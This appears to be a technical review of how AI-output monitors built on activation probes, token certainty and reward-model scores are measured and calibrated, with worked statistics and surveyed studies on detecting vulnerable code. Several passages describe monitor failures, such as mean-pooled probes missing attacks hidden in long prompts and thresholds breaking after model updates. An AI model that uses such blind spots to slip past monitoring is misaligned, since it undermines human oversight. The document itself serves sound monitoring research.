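# Relative and absolute internal signals for monitoring AI outputs

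## Internal signals and the four things a score can be asked to do

Software can record some of the intermediate numbers a language model calculates as it writes. An internal signal is a score computed from those numbers (the model's activations, token probabilities or gradients), not from the text alone. When developers monitor AI outputs, they use internal signals to pick the best of several answers, block a dangerous one, or decide which outputs a person should check.

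Suppose a programmer repairs a function that let attackers read a database, and a monitor scores the old version 0.7 and the repaired version 0.6. The monitor has ranked the two correctly. It then scores a new function 0.6, with no repaired version to compare it with. The earlier pair doesn't show whether the monitor should raise an alarm, because the function that scored 0.6 there was safe, but one with the same score here could easily be dangerous. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, built a monitor that usually scored vulnerable functions above their fixes, and named an absolute threshold as the main step left before deployment.

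A score of this kind is a relative signal, which means that only the differences between scores are informative. An absolute signal supports a decision about one output without any comparison.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 8,192 entries and there are 80 layers.

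A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these vectors to predict some property of a prompt or output, such as whether a function contains a vulnerability. The language model itself stays as it was. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, whose findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs on its Gemini models, set out the simplest design, the linear probe. It has one weight for each entry of the activation vector. For every token, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the products. It then averages these sums over the whole text, adds a constant, and passes the result through a sigmoid function:

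score = σ( (1/n) · Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here xⱼ is the activation vector of token j, n is the number of tokens, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. The sigmoid maps the weighted sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, a sum of about 0.4 gives 0.6, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts w and b to bring the scores of labelled bad examples as close to 1, and those of labelled good examples as close to 0, as the data allow. An operator then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags whatever scores above it.

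*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of pooling tokens, including the mean, the highest-scoring token, the last token, and an "attention" average in which the probe learns how much weight to give each token. Attention did best by a small margin, and the last token did consistently badly.

Pooling also affects the level of the score. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested prompts of up to about a million tokens. The linear probe with mean pooling missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, as one would expect when a few harmful tokens are averaged with a vast amount of harmless code. A maximum has more chances to be high in a longer text. One of the probes that took maxima over tokens missed none of the attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

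Other internal signals need no training. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu et al., 2026) compares several ways of turning those probabilities into a measure of certainty. One is the logarithm of the highest probability. Another is negative entropy, which is high when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. A response's score is the average over its tokens. In all five models studied, punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits got higher certainty than ordinary words, so an answer full of formulas can score higher than one in prose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Another signal is the probability the model gives to "yes" when shown an answer and asked whether it is correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna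 and Calixto, 2026) used this signal with medical questions.

### Measuring a score

Suppose a model writes a vulnerable program and a safe one for each of four coding tasks, and a monitor gives them these made-up scores, where higher means more suspicious.

| Prompt | Vulnerable response | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Login form | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| File upload | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Search page | 0.4 | 0.3 |
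| Date converter | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the monitor flags everything in the top two rows and nothing below them. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad items that a monitor flags, is two in four. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of acceptable items that it flags, is also two in four, so the monitor does no better than chance. Moving the threshold doesn't help much. To catch all four vulnerable programs, the operator also has to flag three of the four safe ones. Choosing the threshold so that the FPR meets a stated limit is called threshold calibration. Here, a limit of zero would put the threshold above 0.8, where the monitor catches only the vulnerable login form.

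An error rate also needs a unit, such as a single occasion for an alarm or a whole task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) considers a monitor that has ten occasions to raise an alarm during one harmless task, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the occasions are independent, about 40% of harmless tasks set off at least one alarm.

The bad program scores above the good one in every row. The paired win-rate, which is the share of matched pairs in which this happens, is therefore 100%, even though the same eight scores are useless as an alarm at 0.5.

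The most common measure in this field is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item scores above a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Pooled AUROC compares every bad response with every good one, regardless of prompt. The table allows 16 comparisons, and the vulnerable program scores higher in 10, so pooled AUROC is 0.625. Within-prompt AUROC compares only responses to the same prompt, and here it is 1. When each prompt has exactly one bad and one good response, within-prompt AUROC and the paired win-rate are equal except in how they treat ties. When prompts have several responses each, Zhou and colleagues compute an AUROC for each prompt and average the results, leaving out prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong.

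*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the relation between the two measures:

pooled AUROC = λ · within-prompt AUROC + (1 − λ) · between-prompt AUROC

In this formula λ is the share of good–bad comparisons that stay inside one prompt. In the table λ is 4/16, the within-prompt part is 1 and the between-prompt part is 0.5, so the result is again 0.625. Real test sets have many more prompts, which makes λ smaller. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examined collections of runs by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps. More than 99.93% of the comparisons behind pooled AUROC involved different tasks or different models. Pooled AUROC on such data therefore shows almost nothing about how well the score separates good from bad attempts at the same task.

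Pooled AUROC can be high even when a score cannot tell successful runs of a task from failed ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues describe an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.900, but its AUROC within each task is 0.5 because all runs of a task get the same score. Zhou and colleagues found that, for every model and certainty measure they tested, token certainty was also better at picking out the questions a model tends to get right than at picking out the right responses to a given question.

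### Four demands

An operator can ask four different things of a score, and they differ in how much distortion of the numbers they tolerate.

| Demand | What the scores can undergo without harm | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Order the responses to one prompt | A different shift for each prompt | Reranking |
| Order outputs across prompts | One increasing rescaling of everything | Auditing |
| Keep a stated error rate at a fixed threshold | Only changes that carry no output across the threshold | Refusal |
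| Give the true probability of failure | No change at all | Decisions by expected cost |

The demands get stricter down the table only in what they require of the numbers, so an imperfect score can meet a strict demand and do badly on a looser one. The predictor of task difficulty ranks runs quite well across tasks but cannot rank them within a task. If a monitor gives every output the same score, equal to the overall failure rate, the score is correct as a probability but cannot rank the outputs. A good result on one demand is therefore weak evidence about the others.

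Reranking means choosing the best of several responses to the same prompt, so it needs only their order. Adding 5 to both scores in the login row does not change which program is the safer choice. Developers train reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers, on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, adding the same prompt-dependent constant to both ratings leaves the predicted choice unchanged, so the comparisons alone cannot determine the overall level of the ratings.

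The prompt offset is the part of a score that all responses to a prompt share. In the table of programs, it causes all the errors. Subtracting 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the four rows leaves every vulnerable program with a score of 0.1 and every safe one with 0, and a threshold of 0.05 would then classify every program correctly. However, a monitor looking at a single new program has no safe version from which to work out the offset.

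Auditing takes outputs from many prompts and sends the most suspicious ones to a reviewer, so offsets that differ between prompts do harm by moving some prompts up the queue and others down. Applying the same strictly increasing rescaling to every score is harmless. An auditor with time for 50 outputs reads the 50 with the highest scores, and squaring nonnegative scores would leave the same 50 at the top. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that when the review budget is fixed, only the ordering of the scores affects the decision, so the scores need not be probabilities. They also show that AUROC averages performance over all possible budgets, so it gives a review of 80% of outputs as much weight as a review of 5%.

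Refusal has no queue to sort, so the monitor has to block or release each output as it arrives, usually by comparing its score with a threshold fixed in advance. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between decisions that share a quota and decisions made independently. Escalation, which sends an output to a more expensive check such as a larger model or a person, can be either kind, depending on whether the operator sorts a day's outputs or routes each one on arrival.

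A fixed threshold is sensitive to rescalings that would never show up in an audit. Squaring the eight scores in the table lowers the two file-upload programs from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.49 and 0.36. At a threshold of 0.5, the TPR and the FPR both fall from 50% to 25%, while every AUROC stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports a similar effect in practice when a language model was replaced with an updated one but the probe and its threshold were kept fixed. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18.

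Even when conditions don't change, AUROC is a poor guide to how much a strict threshold will catch. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an average AUROC above 0.91, but the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%. In a small test reported by Gao, a probe ranked individual agent runs with an AUROC of 0.92 but, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases containing an unsafe run.

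The last thing a score can be asked to do is give the probability of failure. Probability calibration maps scores to numbers that match observed failure rates, so that about one in five outputs with a calibrated score of 0.2 is bad. A sigmoid's output lies between 0 and 1 but often isn't a calibrated probability. Mishra and colleagues found that the raw scores of their medical probes were severely miscalibrated. AUROC doesn't detect miscalibration because, as *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) sets out, a strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves it unchanged. The same rescaling can change the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome.

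One common source of error is a change in the proportion of vulnerable functions between the data used to calibrate a probe and the code it checks. Suppose a probe is perfectly calibrated on data in which half the functions are vulnerable, so a score of 0.6 means odds of three to two that a function is vulnerable. In a codebase where one function in 100 is vulnerable, with everything else the same, the odds for that score become 3/2 × 1/99, a probability of about 1.5%. Where one function in 1,000 is vulnerable, the probability is about 0.15%.

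An operator who wants to minimize expected cost needs this number. Flores and colleagues show that with calibrated probabilities, the best threshold equals the relative cost of a false alarm. If missing a vulnerability costs 99 times as much as a needless review, the operator should order a review whenever the probability exceeds 1%. The function that scored 0.6 would be reviewed in the first codebase but not in the second.

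## Why a score can rank well and still fail at a fixed threshold

The monitor in the table of four coding tasks scored every vulnerable program higher than its safe counterpart, but it did no better than chance at a threshold of 0.5 because of the prompt offset. A small statistical model shows how much error an offset of a given size causes and how much error would remain without it.

### The offset model

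Write the score as a sum of three parts:

score = prompt offset + quality effect + noise

The offset is the same for all responses to a prompt and varies between prompts with standard deviation B. The quality effect is d for a bad response and 0 for an acceptable one. The noise varies between responses with standard deviation W.

Some assumptions keep the mathematics simple. Offsets and noise are normally distributed and independent of each other. The values of d and W are the same on every prompt. Failure is equally likely on every prompt, so the offset holds no information about whether a response is bad.

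Take one bad and one acceptable response to the same prompt and subtract their scores. The offset cancels, which leaves d plus the difference between two noise terms. That difference has variance W² + W² = 2W². The bad response scores higher whenever the result is positive, so

within-prompt AUROC = Φ( d / (√2 · W) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the two responses come from different prompts, two unrelated offsets stay in the subtraction and add 2B² to the variance:

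cross-prompt AUROC = Φ( d / √(2(W² + B²)) )

Suppose bad responses score d = 2 higher than good ones on average, scores within a prompt have a standard deviation of W = 1, and prompts' baseline scores have a standard deviation of B = 3. When a bad and a good response answer the same prompt, the difference between their scores averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the bad response scores higher 92% of the time. When they answer different prompts, the difference still averages 2, but its standard deviation is 4.47, and the bad response scores higher only 67% of the time (an AUROC of 0.67).

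A strict threshold does far worse. Across all prompts, the scores of acceptable outputs have a standard deviation of √(1 + 9) = 3.16. To hold the false positive rate at 1%, the operator must set the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean of 0, at 7.36. Bad outputs average 2 with the same spread, so only 4.5% of them reach it.

The alarms are also spread very unevenly across prompts. The false positive rate averages 1%, but almost no individual prompt has a rate close to that. On a typical prompt, with an offset of 0, a bad response needs noise of more than five standard deviations to reach the threshold of 7.36, so in practice the monitor never flags anything. On a prompt with an offset of 6, it flags 74% of bad responses and 9% of acceptable ones. At an offset of 9, it flags nearly every bad response, but also 95% of acceptable ones.

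### Offsets and weak tails are separate problems

In the next table, d = 2 and W = 1 throughout, and only the offset spread changes. The accuracy column is for the case where half of all outputs are bad and the threshold is midway between the two averages.

| Offset spread B | Within-prompt AUROC | Cross-prompt AUROC | Accuracy on single outputs | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 84% | 37% |
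| 1 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 76% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 67% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 62% | 4.5% |

Even with no offsets, the monitor misses 63% of bad outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. That rate requires a threshold of 2.33, and bad outputs score 2 on average, so more than half of them fall below it. These misses come from the overlap between the scores of acceptable and bad outputs, which removing offsets can't eliminate.

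A better probe can't easily make up for offsets either. Doubling d to 4 while B stays at 3 raises within-prompt AUROC to 0.998, but the true positive rate at the 1% limit is still only 14%. To catch 90% of bad outputs at that limit, d has to be about 3.6 times the total spread of the scores, which means 3.6 without offsets and 11.4 with them.

In this model, a score with a pooled AUROC of 0.95 catches half of bad outputs at a 1% false positive rate, and catching 90% requires an AUROC of about 0.995. A score with an AUROC of 0.91 catches about a third, roughly in line with the probes of McKenzie and colleagues, which averaged an AUROC just above 0.91 and caught at most 43%.

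The correspondence depends on good and bad scores having the same spread. When the spreads differ, and the true and false positive rates are both expressed in standard deviations of a normal curve, the trade-off between them is a straight line with intercept b and slope k. The slope is the spread of good scores divided by the spread of bad ones. *Forgetting in visual working memory* gives the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate as Φ(b / √(1 + k²)). Setting k to 1 recovers the formulas above.

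Many combinations of b and k produce the same AUROC. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 catches 37% of bad outputs at the 1% limit if the spreads are equal. It catches 66% if bad scores are twice as spread out as acceptable ones, and 17% if acceptable scores are 1.5 times as spread out as bad ones. Even with normally distributed scores, an operator cannot infer the catch rate from the AUROC and has to measure it at the threshold.

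### How large offsets are, and when they are informative

Estimating B takes several responses per prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) estimated it for six reward models by measuring the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts. On HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people rated for helpfulness, the share was 0.34 to 0.64 for the reward models and about zero for the human ratings. The models therefore scored answers to some prompts consistently higher than answers to others, although people did not rate those answers higher.

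With d = 2, W = 1 and half the responses bad, shares of 0.34 and 0.64 correspond to a B of about 1.0 and 1.9. The example with B = 3 therefore assumes a larger B than these reward models showed, but values from 1.0 to 1.9 would still cut the catch rate from 37% to between 18% and 8%. The conversion is only a guide to probes, which may have larger or smaller offsets.

In the older HelpSteer collection, 0.26 of the variation in human ratings was between prompts, or 0.32 to 0.42 after correcting for noise in the ratings, so some prompts did have better answers than others. The between-prompt share was higher for the models' scores, at 0.45 to 0.65, so their offsets probably reflected both real differences in quality and something else.

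On such data, the assumption that failure is equally likely on every prompt does not hold. Suppose that, in the worked example, the prompts behind bad outputs have offsets that average 3 points higher than those behind acceptable ones, with the spread unchanged. Cross-prompt AUROC becomes Φ(5/4.47), or 0.87, and the true positive rate at 1% FPR rises from 4.5% to 23%. If the offsets average 2 points lower instead, they cancel the quality effect, and cross-prompt AUROC is 0.5. Within-prompt AUROC is 0.92 in both cases.

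Removing an informative offset makes selection across prompts worse. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had each reward model choose the top 30% of answers from a pool covering many HelpSteer prompts. They then subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt, and repeated the selection. The ranking within each prompt stayed the same, but the average helpfulness of the chosen answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

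A score cutoff that kept 30% of answers on one part of HelpSteer kept 26% to 35% on another part. On HelpSteer2, the same cutoff kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of that increase may be justified, because the answers in the two collections come from different sources. When the researchers instead chose a cutoff to limit the share of unhelpful answers among those kept, that share stayed within five percentage points of its original value for four of the six models.

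### Forced choice and yes/no judgments

Psychologists have long used signal detection theory to explain how comparing two things differs from judging one. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) explains that the theory treats recognition as a memory signal that a person compares with a decision criterion. A witness who sees a single suspect, in what police call a showup, must answer yes or no, and identifies the suspect if the signal exceeds the criterion. The criterion corresponds to a monitor's threshold, and the theory's hit rate and false alarm rate are the TPR and FPR.

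In a two-alternative forced choice, the observer gets two items and has to pick the one that is the target. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that this task needs no fixed criterion, because the observer can choose the item that produces the larger response. The expected proportion of correct choices equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). Within-prompt AUROC is therefore a monitor's expected success rate at forced choice between two responses to the same prompt, whereas deciding whether to refuse a single output is a yes/no task.

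In the worked example, the monitor gets 92% of forced choices right and at best 62% of yes/no judgments. Even with B at zero, the figures are 92% and 84%, because a forced choice uses two scores and a yes/no judgment uses one. The offset causes the further drop from 84% to 62%, because it cancels when two scores are compared but adds to the uncertainty about a single score.

A formula from 1927 covers both situations. Thurstone (1927), in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, stated the law of comparative judgment as

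S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here S₁ and S₂ are the positions of two stimuli on a psychological scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of the impressions they make. The term x₁₂ is the proportion of judgments that favour the first stimulus, converted to standard deviations of a normal curve. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* defines r as the correlation between the two impressions' deviations in the same judgment.

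In the offset model, both spreads are √(B² + W²). Two responses to the same prompt share the offset, so their correlation is r = B² / (B² + W²), which is 0.9 in the example. The square root in Thurstone's law then reduces to √2 · W, as in the within-prompt formula. For responses to different prompts, r is zero and the square root is √(2(B² + W²)). The two AUROC formulas are therefore Thurstone's law with and without the correlation.

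Research on police lineups applies the same idea to faces. The people in a lineup share features, so a witness's memory signals for them are correlated. In the Ensemble model, one of the accounts Yang and colleagues review, the witness compares each face's signal with the lineup average. The model predicts better discrimination as the correlation grows. *Enabling witnesses to actively explore faces and reinstate study-test pose* offers this as a possible reason why witnesses tell guilty from innocent suspects better in lineups than in showups.

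A yes/no criterion also has to change with the material. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* contrasts detecting a sound with choosing whether it came from the left or the right. The best criterion for detection depends on the sound levels in the session, while the ideal criterion for the left/right choice can stay the same. The researchers suggested that this difference could affect how variable the measurements are, though the effect in their data was subtle.

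### What pooled AUROC can't reveal

In the earlier formula for pooled AUROC, the weight λ on the within-prompt part is the share of good–bad pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt. If a test set has N prompts, each with g good and g bad responses, then each prompt contributes g² such pairs and the whole set contains (Ng)² good–bad pairs. So λ = 1/N, regardless of how many responses each prompt has. With 100 prompts, the monitor from the worked example has a pooled AUROC of 0.01 × 0.92 + 0.99 × 0.67, or about 0.67, so its excellent ranking within prompts has little effect on the pooled score.

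If the test set has just one response per prompt, no pair shares a prompt, so λ is zero and the within-prompt part cannot be measured. The monitor with B = 3 and W = 1 has the same total variance, 10, as one with B = 1 and W = 3. With d = 2 for both, their scores on single responses have identical distributions, pooled AUROCs of 0.67 and the same error rates at every threshold. But given two responses to the same prompt, the first monitor ranks them correctly 92% of the time and the second only 68%. Testing a second response to each prompt would reveal this difference, which adding more prompts with one response each would not.

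A high pooled AUROC from such data doesn't prove that a signal can tell good responses from bad ones to the same prompt either, since the predictor of task difficulty described earlier can also score high. With one response per question, the remaining option is to test whether an internal signal predicts failure better than the question alone does. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* includes such a test.

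When a question has several attempts, a natural baseline predicts whether each attempt succeeds from the success rate of the others. If six of ten attempts are correct, this baseline scores each correct attempt 5/9 and each incorrect attempt 6/9. It therefore ranks every incorrect attempt above every correct one, so its within-prompt AUROC is 0 by construction. Evaluators should compare a probe's within-prompt AUROC with 0.5 rather than with the baseline's 0.

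### Why training on pairs leaves the level open

An offset can arise when nothing in a score's training discourages it, as with reward models trained on comparisons. Comparisons are appealing in practice because people are better at relative judgments than at absolute ones, as Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, a study of essay marking.

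The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives the preferred answer a score r⁺ and the rejected one a score r⁻, and sets

probability of the observed preference = σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

loss = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

Adding any function of the prompt, c(prompt), to every score leaves the difference unchanged, since (r⁺ + c) − (r⁻ + c) = r⁺ − r⁻, so the probability and the loss also stay the same. Training therefore provides no basis for choosing c, and more comparisons of the same kind don't help. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that when Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences for one prompt exactly and comparisons link all the answers, the scores are unique up to an added constant.

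*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The preferred and rejected answers score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on the other. The model orders both pairs correctly, and both have the same loss, about 0.31, because each difference is 1. But the rejected answer scoring 100 outranks the preferred answer scoring 1, and any threshold between 1 and 100 accepts both answers to the first prompt and neither answer to the second. Shifting each pair's scores to 0.5 and −0.5 does not change the loss, but a threshold of 0 then accepts both preferred answers and rejects the other two.

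Experiments by Xu and colleagues show that leaving the overall level of the scores unfixed can reduce accuracy in practice. They trained reward models to predict individual users' preferences, had the models label single answers as liked or disliked, and trained them again on the confident labels. In four settings, this second stage lowered accuracy for users already in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points. They then added a penalty on the squared average of each pair's two scores, which pulls that average towards zero. With the penalty, the second stage raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. Without the second stage, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so a test on pairs alone would not have shown that it mattered.

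However, the penalty sets the zero point only by convention. If both answers in a pair are dangerous, it still pushes the less dangerous one's score above zero and the other's below, because comparisons show which answer is better but not whether either is acceptable.

Ratings of individual answers do constrain the level of a model's scores. If people rate an answer 3 out of 4 and the model is trained to match that rating, adding 100 to the model's score produces a large error. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated this effect by splitting the squared error for each prompt into two parts, one for errors in the differences between answers and one for the gap between the model's average score and the average human rating. They trained otherwise identical models with and without the second part, using four rated answers per prompt.

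At the larger of the two model sizes, the version trained without the averages ranked answers within a prompt slightly better, ordering 76.1% of pairs correctly versus 75.3%. But among each version's top 30% of answers across prompts, people had rated those from the version trained on the averages 0.118 points higher. The smaller size showed the same pattern. Picking a version by its accuracy on pairs would therefore have meant picking the one that was worse at selecting answers across prompts.

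### When the argument applies to probes

Whether a probe inherits this problem depends on how researchers fit it. Split a response's activation vector x into a part u that all responses to the prompt share and a part v of its own. A linear probe's score before the sigmoid is then

w·x + b = w·u + w·v + b

and w·u is the prompt offset. Some researchers fit w to the difference between the activations of a bad and a good response. Both b and w·u cancel in that difference, so the training never penalizes a large offset. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward-model training in the same terms, as logistic regression on reward differences.

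The offset of a linear probe is constrained, unlike the function c in the Bradley–Terry argument, because w also has to separate the pairs. But scores along a direction that separates pairs well may still vary a lot between prompts. In a numerical example from Xu and colleagues, a response has two features. On each feature, the difference between the good and bad members of a pair has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The pair's average has a variance between prompts of 9 on the first feature and 1 on the second.

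The two features are equally useful for ranking pairs, and the best probe for that task weights them equally. It orders 92% of pairs correctly but classifies only 62% of single responses correctly at a threshold of zero. The best probe for classifying single responses gives the second feature more than seven times the weight of the first. It gets 68% of single responses and 87% of pairs right.

Fitting a probe on prompt-centred activations has a similar effect. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* did this in one analysis, subtracting the average activation of a prompt's responses from each response's activation before training. This is a sensible way to look for information about individual attempts, because it keeps the probe from using the question's difficulty. But a deployed monitor that receives only one response has no average to subtract. If it applies the same weights to the raw activations,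 its score includes the offset w·u again.

The identification argument does not apply to a probe fitted on absolute labels, such as 1 for each vulnerable function and 0 for each safe one, because each example adds its own loss. If the probe gives a safe function a score of 100 before the sigmoid, that example adds a loss of about 100, even if the probe scores the vulnerable version higher. Training therefore pushes the overall level of the scores towards one that fits the labelled data.

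A linear probe trained to separate good outputs from bad can still have offsets, meaning that its scores run higher on some topics than on others. There may be no set of weights that both separates good from bad and cancels every difference between topics. If database code in the training data is vulnerable more often than date-handling code, scoring database code higher lowers the loss. That offset is useful as long as the difference in failure rates lasts, but it makes the scores misleading once the rates change. The labels also don't constrain the score level on kinds of prompts missing from the training data.

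### Where offsets come from

Scores may cluster by prompt because all answers to a prompt share a topic. To test whether the clustering comes from the prompt itself or from what its answers have in common, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the same answers again. Answers that originally belonged to the same prompt still received similar scores from every model, so the clustering came at least partly from the answers' shared content or style. However, a prompt's average score was no longer a good guide to quality. Its correlation with the prompt's average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The test doesn't separate topic from other features that the answers share, such as their form.

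The form of a text directly affects scores built from token probabilities. Digits and symbols have higher certainty, as described earlier, which raises the average for prompts that call for formulas. Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect inside words that are split into several tokens. The later pieces have higher average certainty than the first, probably because the beginning of a word makes its ending easier to predict. A text full of long technical terms can therefore have higher average certainty whether or not it is correct. Leaving out the later pieces did not consistently improve the ranking of responses.

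Form shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally only when they share the same form. If one answer is a bulleted list and the other is prose, a preference for lists changes their ranking. Xing shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, so a score that fits people's choices well doesn't necessarily measure what people would value after careful thought.

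The effect of length on a score depends on how the probe pools token scores. If it takes the maximum, scores for harmless text rise with length. If harmless tokens had independent, standard normal scores, the highest of 100 would average about 2.5, and the highest of a million about 4.9. Real token scores are not independent, but their maximum also rises with length, which is consistent with one probe in Kramár and colleagues' tests flagging 82% of long harmless prompts. If the probe takes the mean, the level for harmless text can stay the same, and length mainly shrinks the quality effect d, because harmless tokens dilute the harmful ones.

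The chat template, the fixed wording and markers that software wraps around each turn of a conversation, is another possible source. A token's activations depend on the tokens before it, so a template can shift the scores of all later tokens. If the template never changes, a threshold chosen with it in place already allows for the shift. The threshold can fail when the template differs between the calibration data and live traffic, or between two products that share a monitor. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who learned a template's offset while training a language model against a reward model and subtracted it from the rewards. That correction was for reward models, so an operator would have to measure the shift separately for a probe.

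## Experiments in which signals separate pairs but give no reliable verdict

An experiment can show that a score ranks well but fails at a threshold only if it tests both the ranking and the threshold on data the score was not fitted to. Two recent studies of code security tested only the ranking on such data, so they do not show whether a threshold would have worked.

### Ranking vulnerable functions above their fixes

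Many companies write code with commercial AI agents whose activations they cannot see. Wiryadi therefore had a second, open model read the code, and fitted a linear probe to that model's activations. Wiryadi trained the probe on Python functions from SVEN, a collection of code from before and after security fixes. The functions covered four types of weakness, including SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into an input.

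Wiryadi tested the probes on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from another collection, PatchEval, excluding any that shared a weakness type with the training data. In 147 of the remaining cases, the fix changed a single function. The probes scored the vulnerable function above its fixed version in 61% to 67% of these pairs, depending on which of five models served as the reviewer. On weakness types that did appear in the training data, the range was about 65% to 80%, although those cases included fixes that changed several functions.

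Wiryadi also asked the reviewers directly whether each function was vulnerable. The probability they gave to "yes" ranked 34% to 58% of pairs correctly. The probe did better than every prompt on every model, but its lead over the prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant for only one of the five models, so a careful prompt may recover much of the same signal.

Wiryadi tested a fixed threshold only on held-out functions with the four weaknesses from the training data, not on the unseen weakness types. At a threshold of 0.5, the probes classified 72% to 77% of 152 functions correctly, while the prompted answers were correct about half the time. The study shows a modest ranking signal that carries over to new weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a fixed threshold fails on them.

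Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, found a much stronger ranking signal in C and C++ code. They fitted probes to the activations of six models and tested them on unseen software projects. The probes ordered 81% to 82% of 1,000 pairs correctly, compared with 45% to 55% for the models' own probability of "yes" on the same pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk scored the probes only by ranking, not against a threshold.

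Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, studied C functions from before and after security fixes, including 1,618 pairs from one collection. For each layer of a model, they subtracted the average activation of the safe functions from that of the vulnerable ones to get a direction. In 87% to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable function lay further along this direction than its fix. But when they trained a probe to label functions one at a time, its AUROC peaked at 0.648.

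The comparison is inexact because the ranking used a difference of averages, while the labelling used logistic regression on compressed activations. Still, the second method could extract some information from the activations, since the same kind of probe distinguished one type of weakness from another, such as a buffer overflow from an injection flaw, with a median AUROC of 0.877.

### Identical verdicts and the flag rate

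A written verdict can fail more simply than a probe, by being the same for both members of a pair. In Wiryadi's tests, the reviewers gave the vulnerable function and its fixed version the same verdict in 72% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. They flagged the vulnerable function and cleared the fixed version in only 1% to 13%.

Cichoń and Dmitruk studied this behaviour in 68 models. A model can flag only the vulnerable function, which is correct, or flag only the fix, which is reversed. It can also flag both or clear both. To work out what a model would score without reading the code, they defined a null model that flags every function with the same probability p, independently of what it contains. Its results are

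both flagged = p²

both cleared = (1 − p)²

correct = reversed = p(1 − p)

If the null model flags each function independently with probability 0.8, it flags both functions in 64% of pairs, clears both in 4%, gets 16% right and reverses the other 16%. Correct and reversed pairs are equally common at any probability, so the difference between their shares, which Cichoń and Dmitruk call the net score, is zero. The net score is more informative than the share of correct pairs, because tossing a coin for each function gets 25% of pairs right, more than 65 of the 68 models did.

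Evaluations of vulnerability detection usually report accuracy or F1 instead. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable, with the true positive rate. When half the functions are vulnerable, the null model has a precision of 0.5 and a true positive rate of p, so

F1 = 2 · 0.5 · p / (0.5 + p) = 2p / (1 + 2p)

The null model's F1 rises with the share of functions it flags. Flagging a tenth of all functions at random gives 0.17, flagging half gives 0.50, and flagging all of them gives 0.67.

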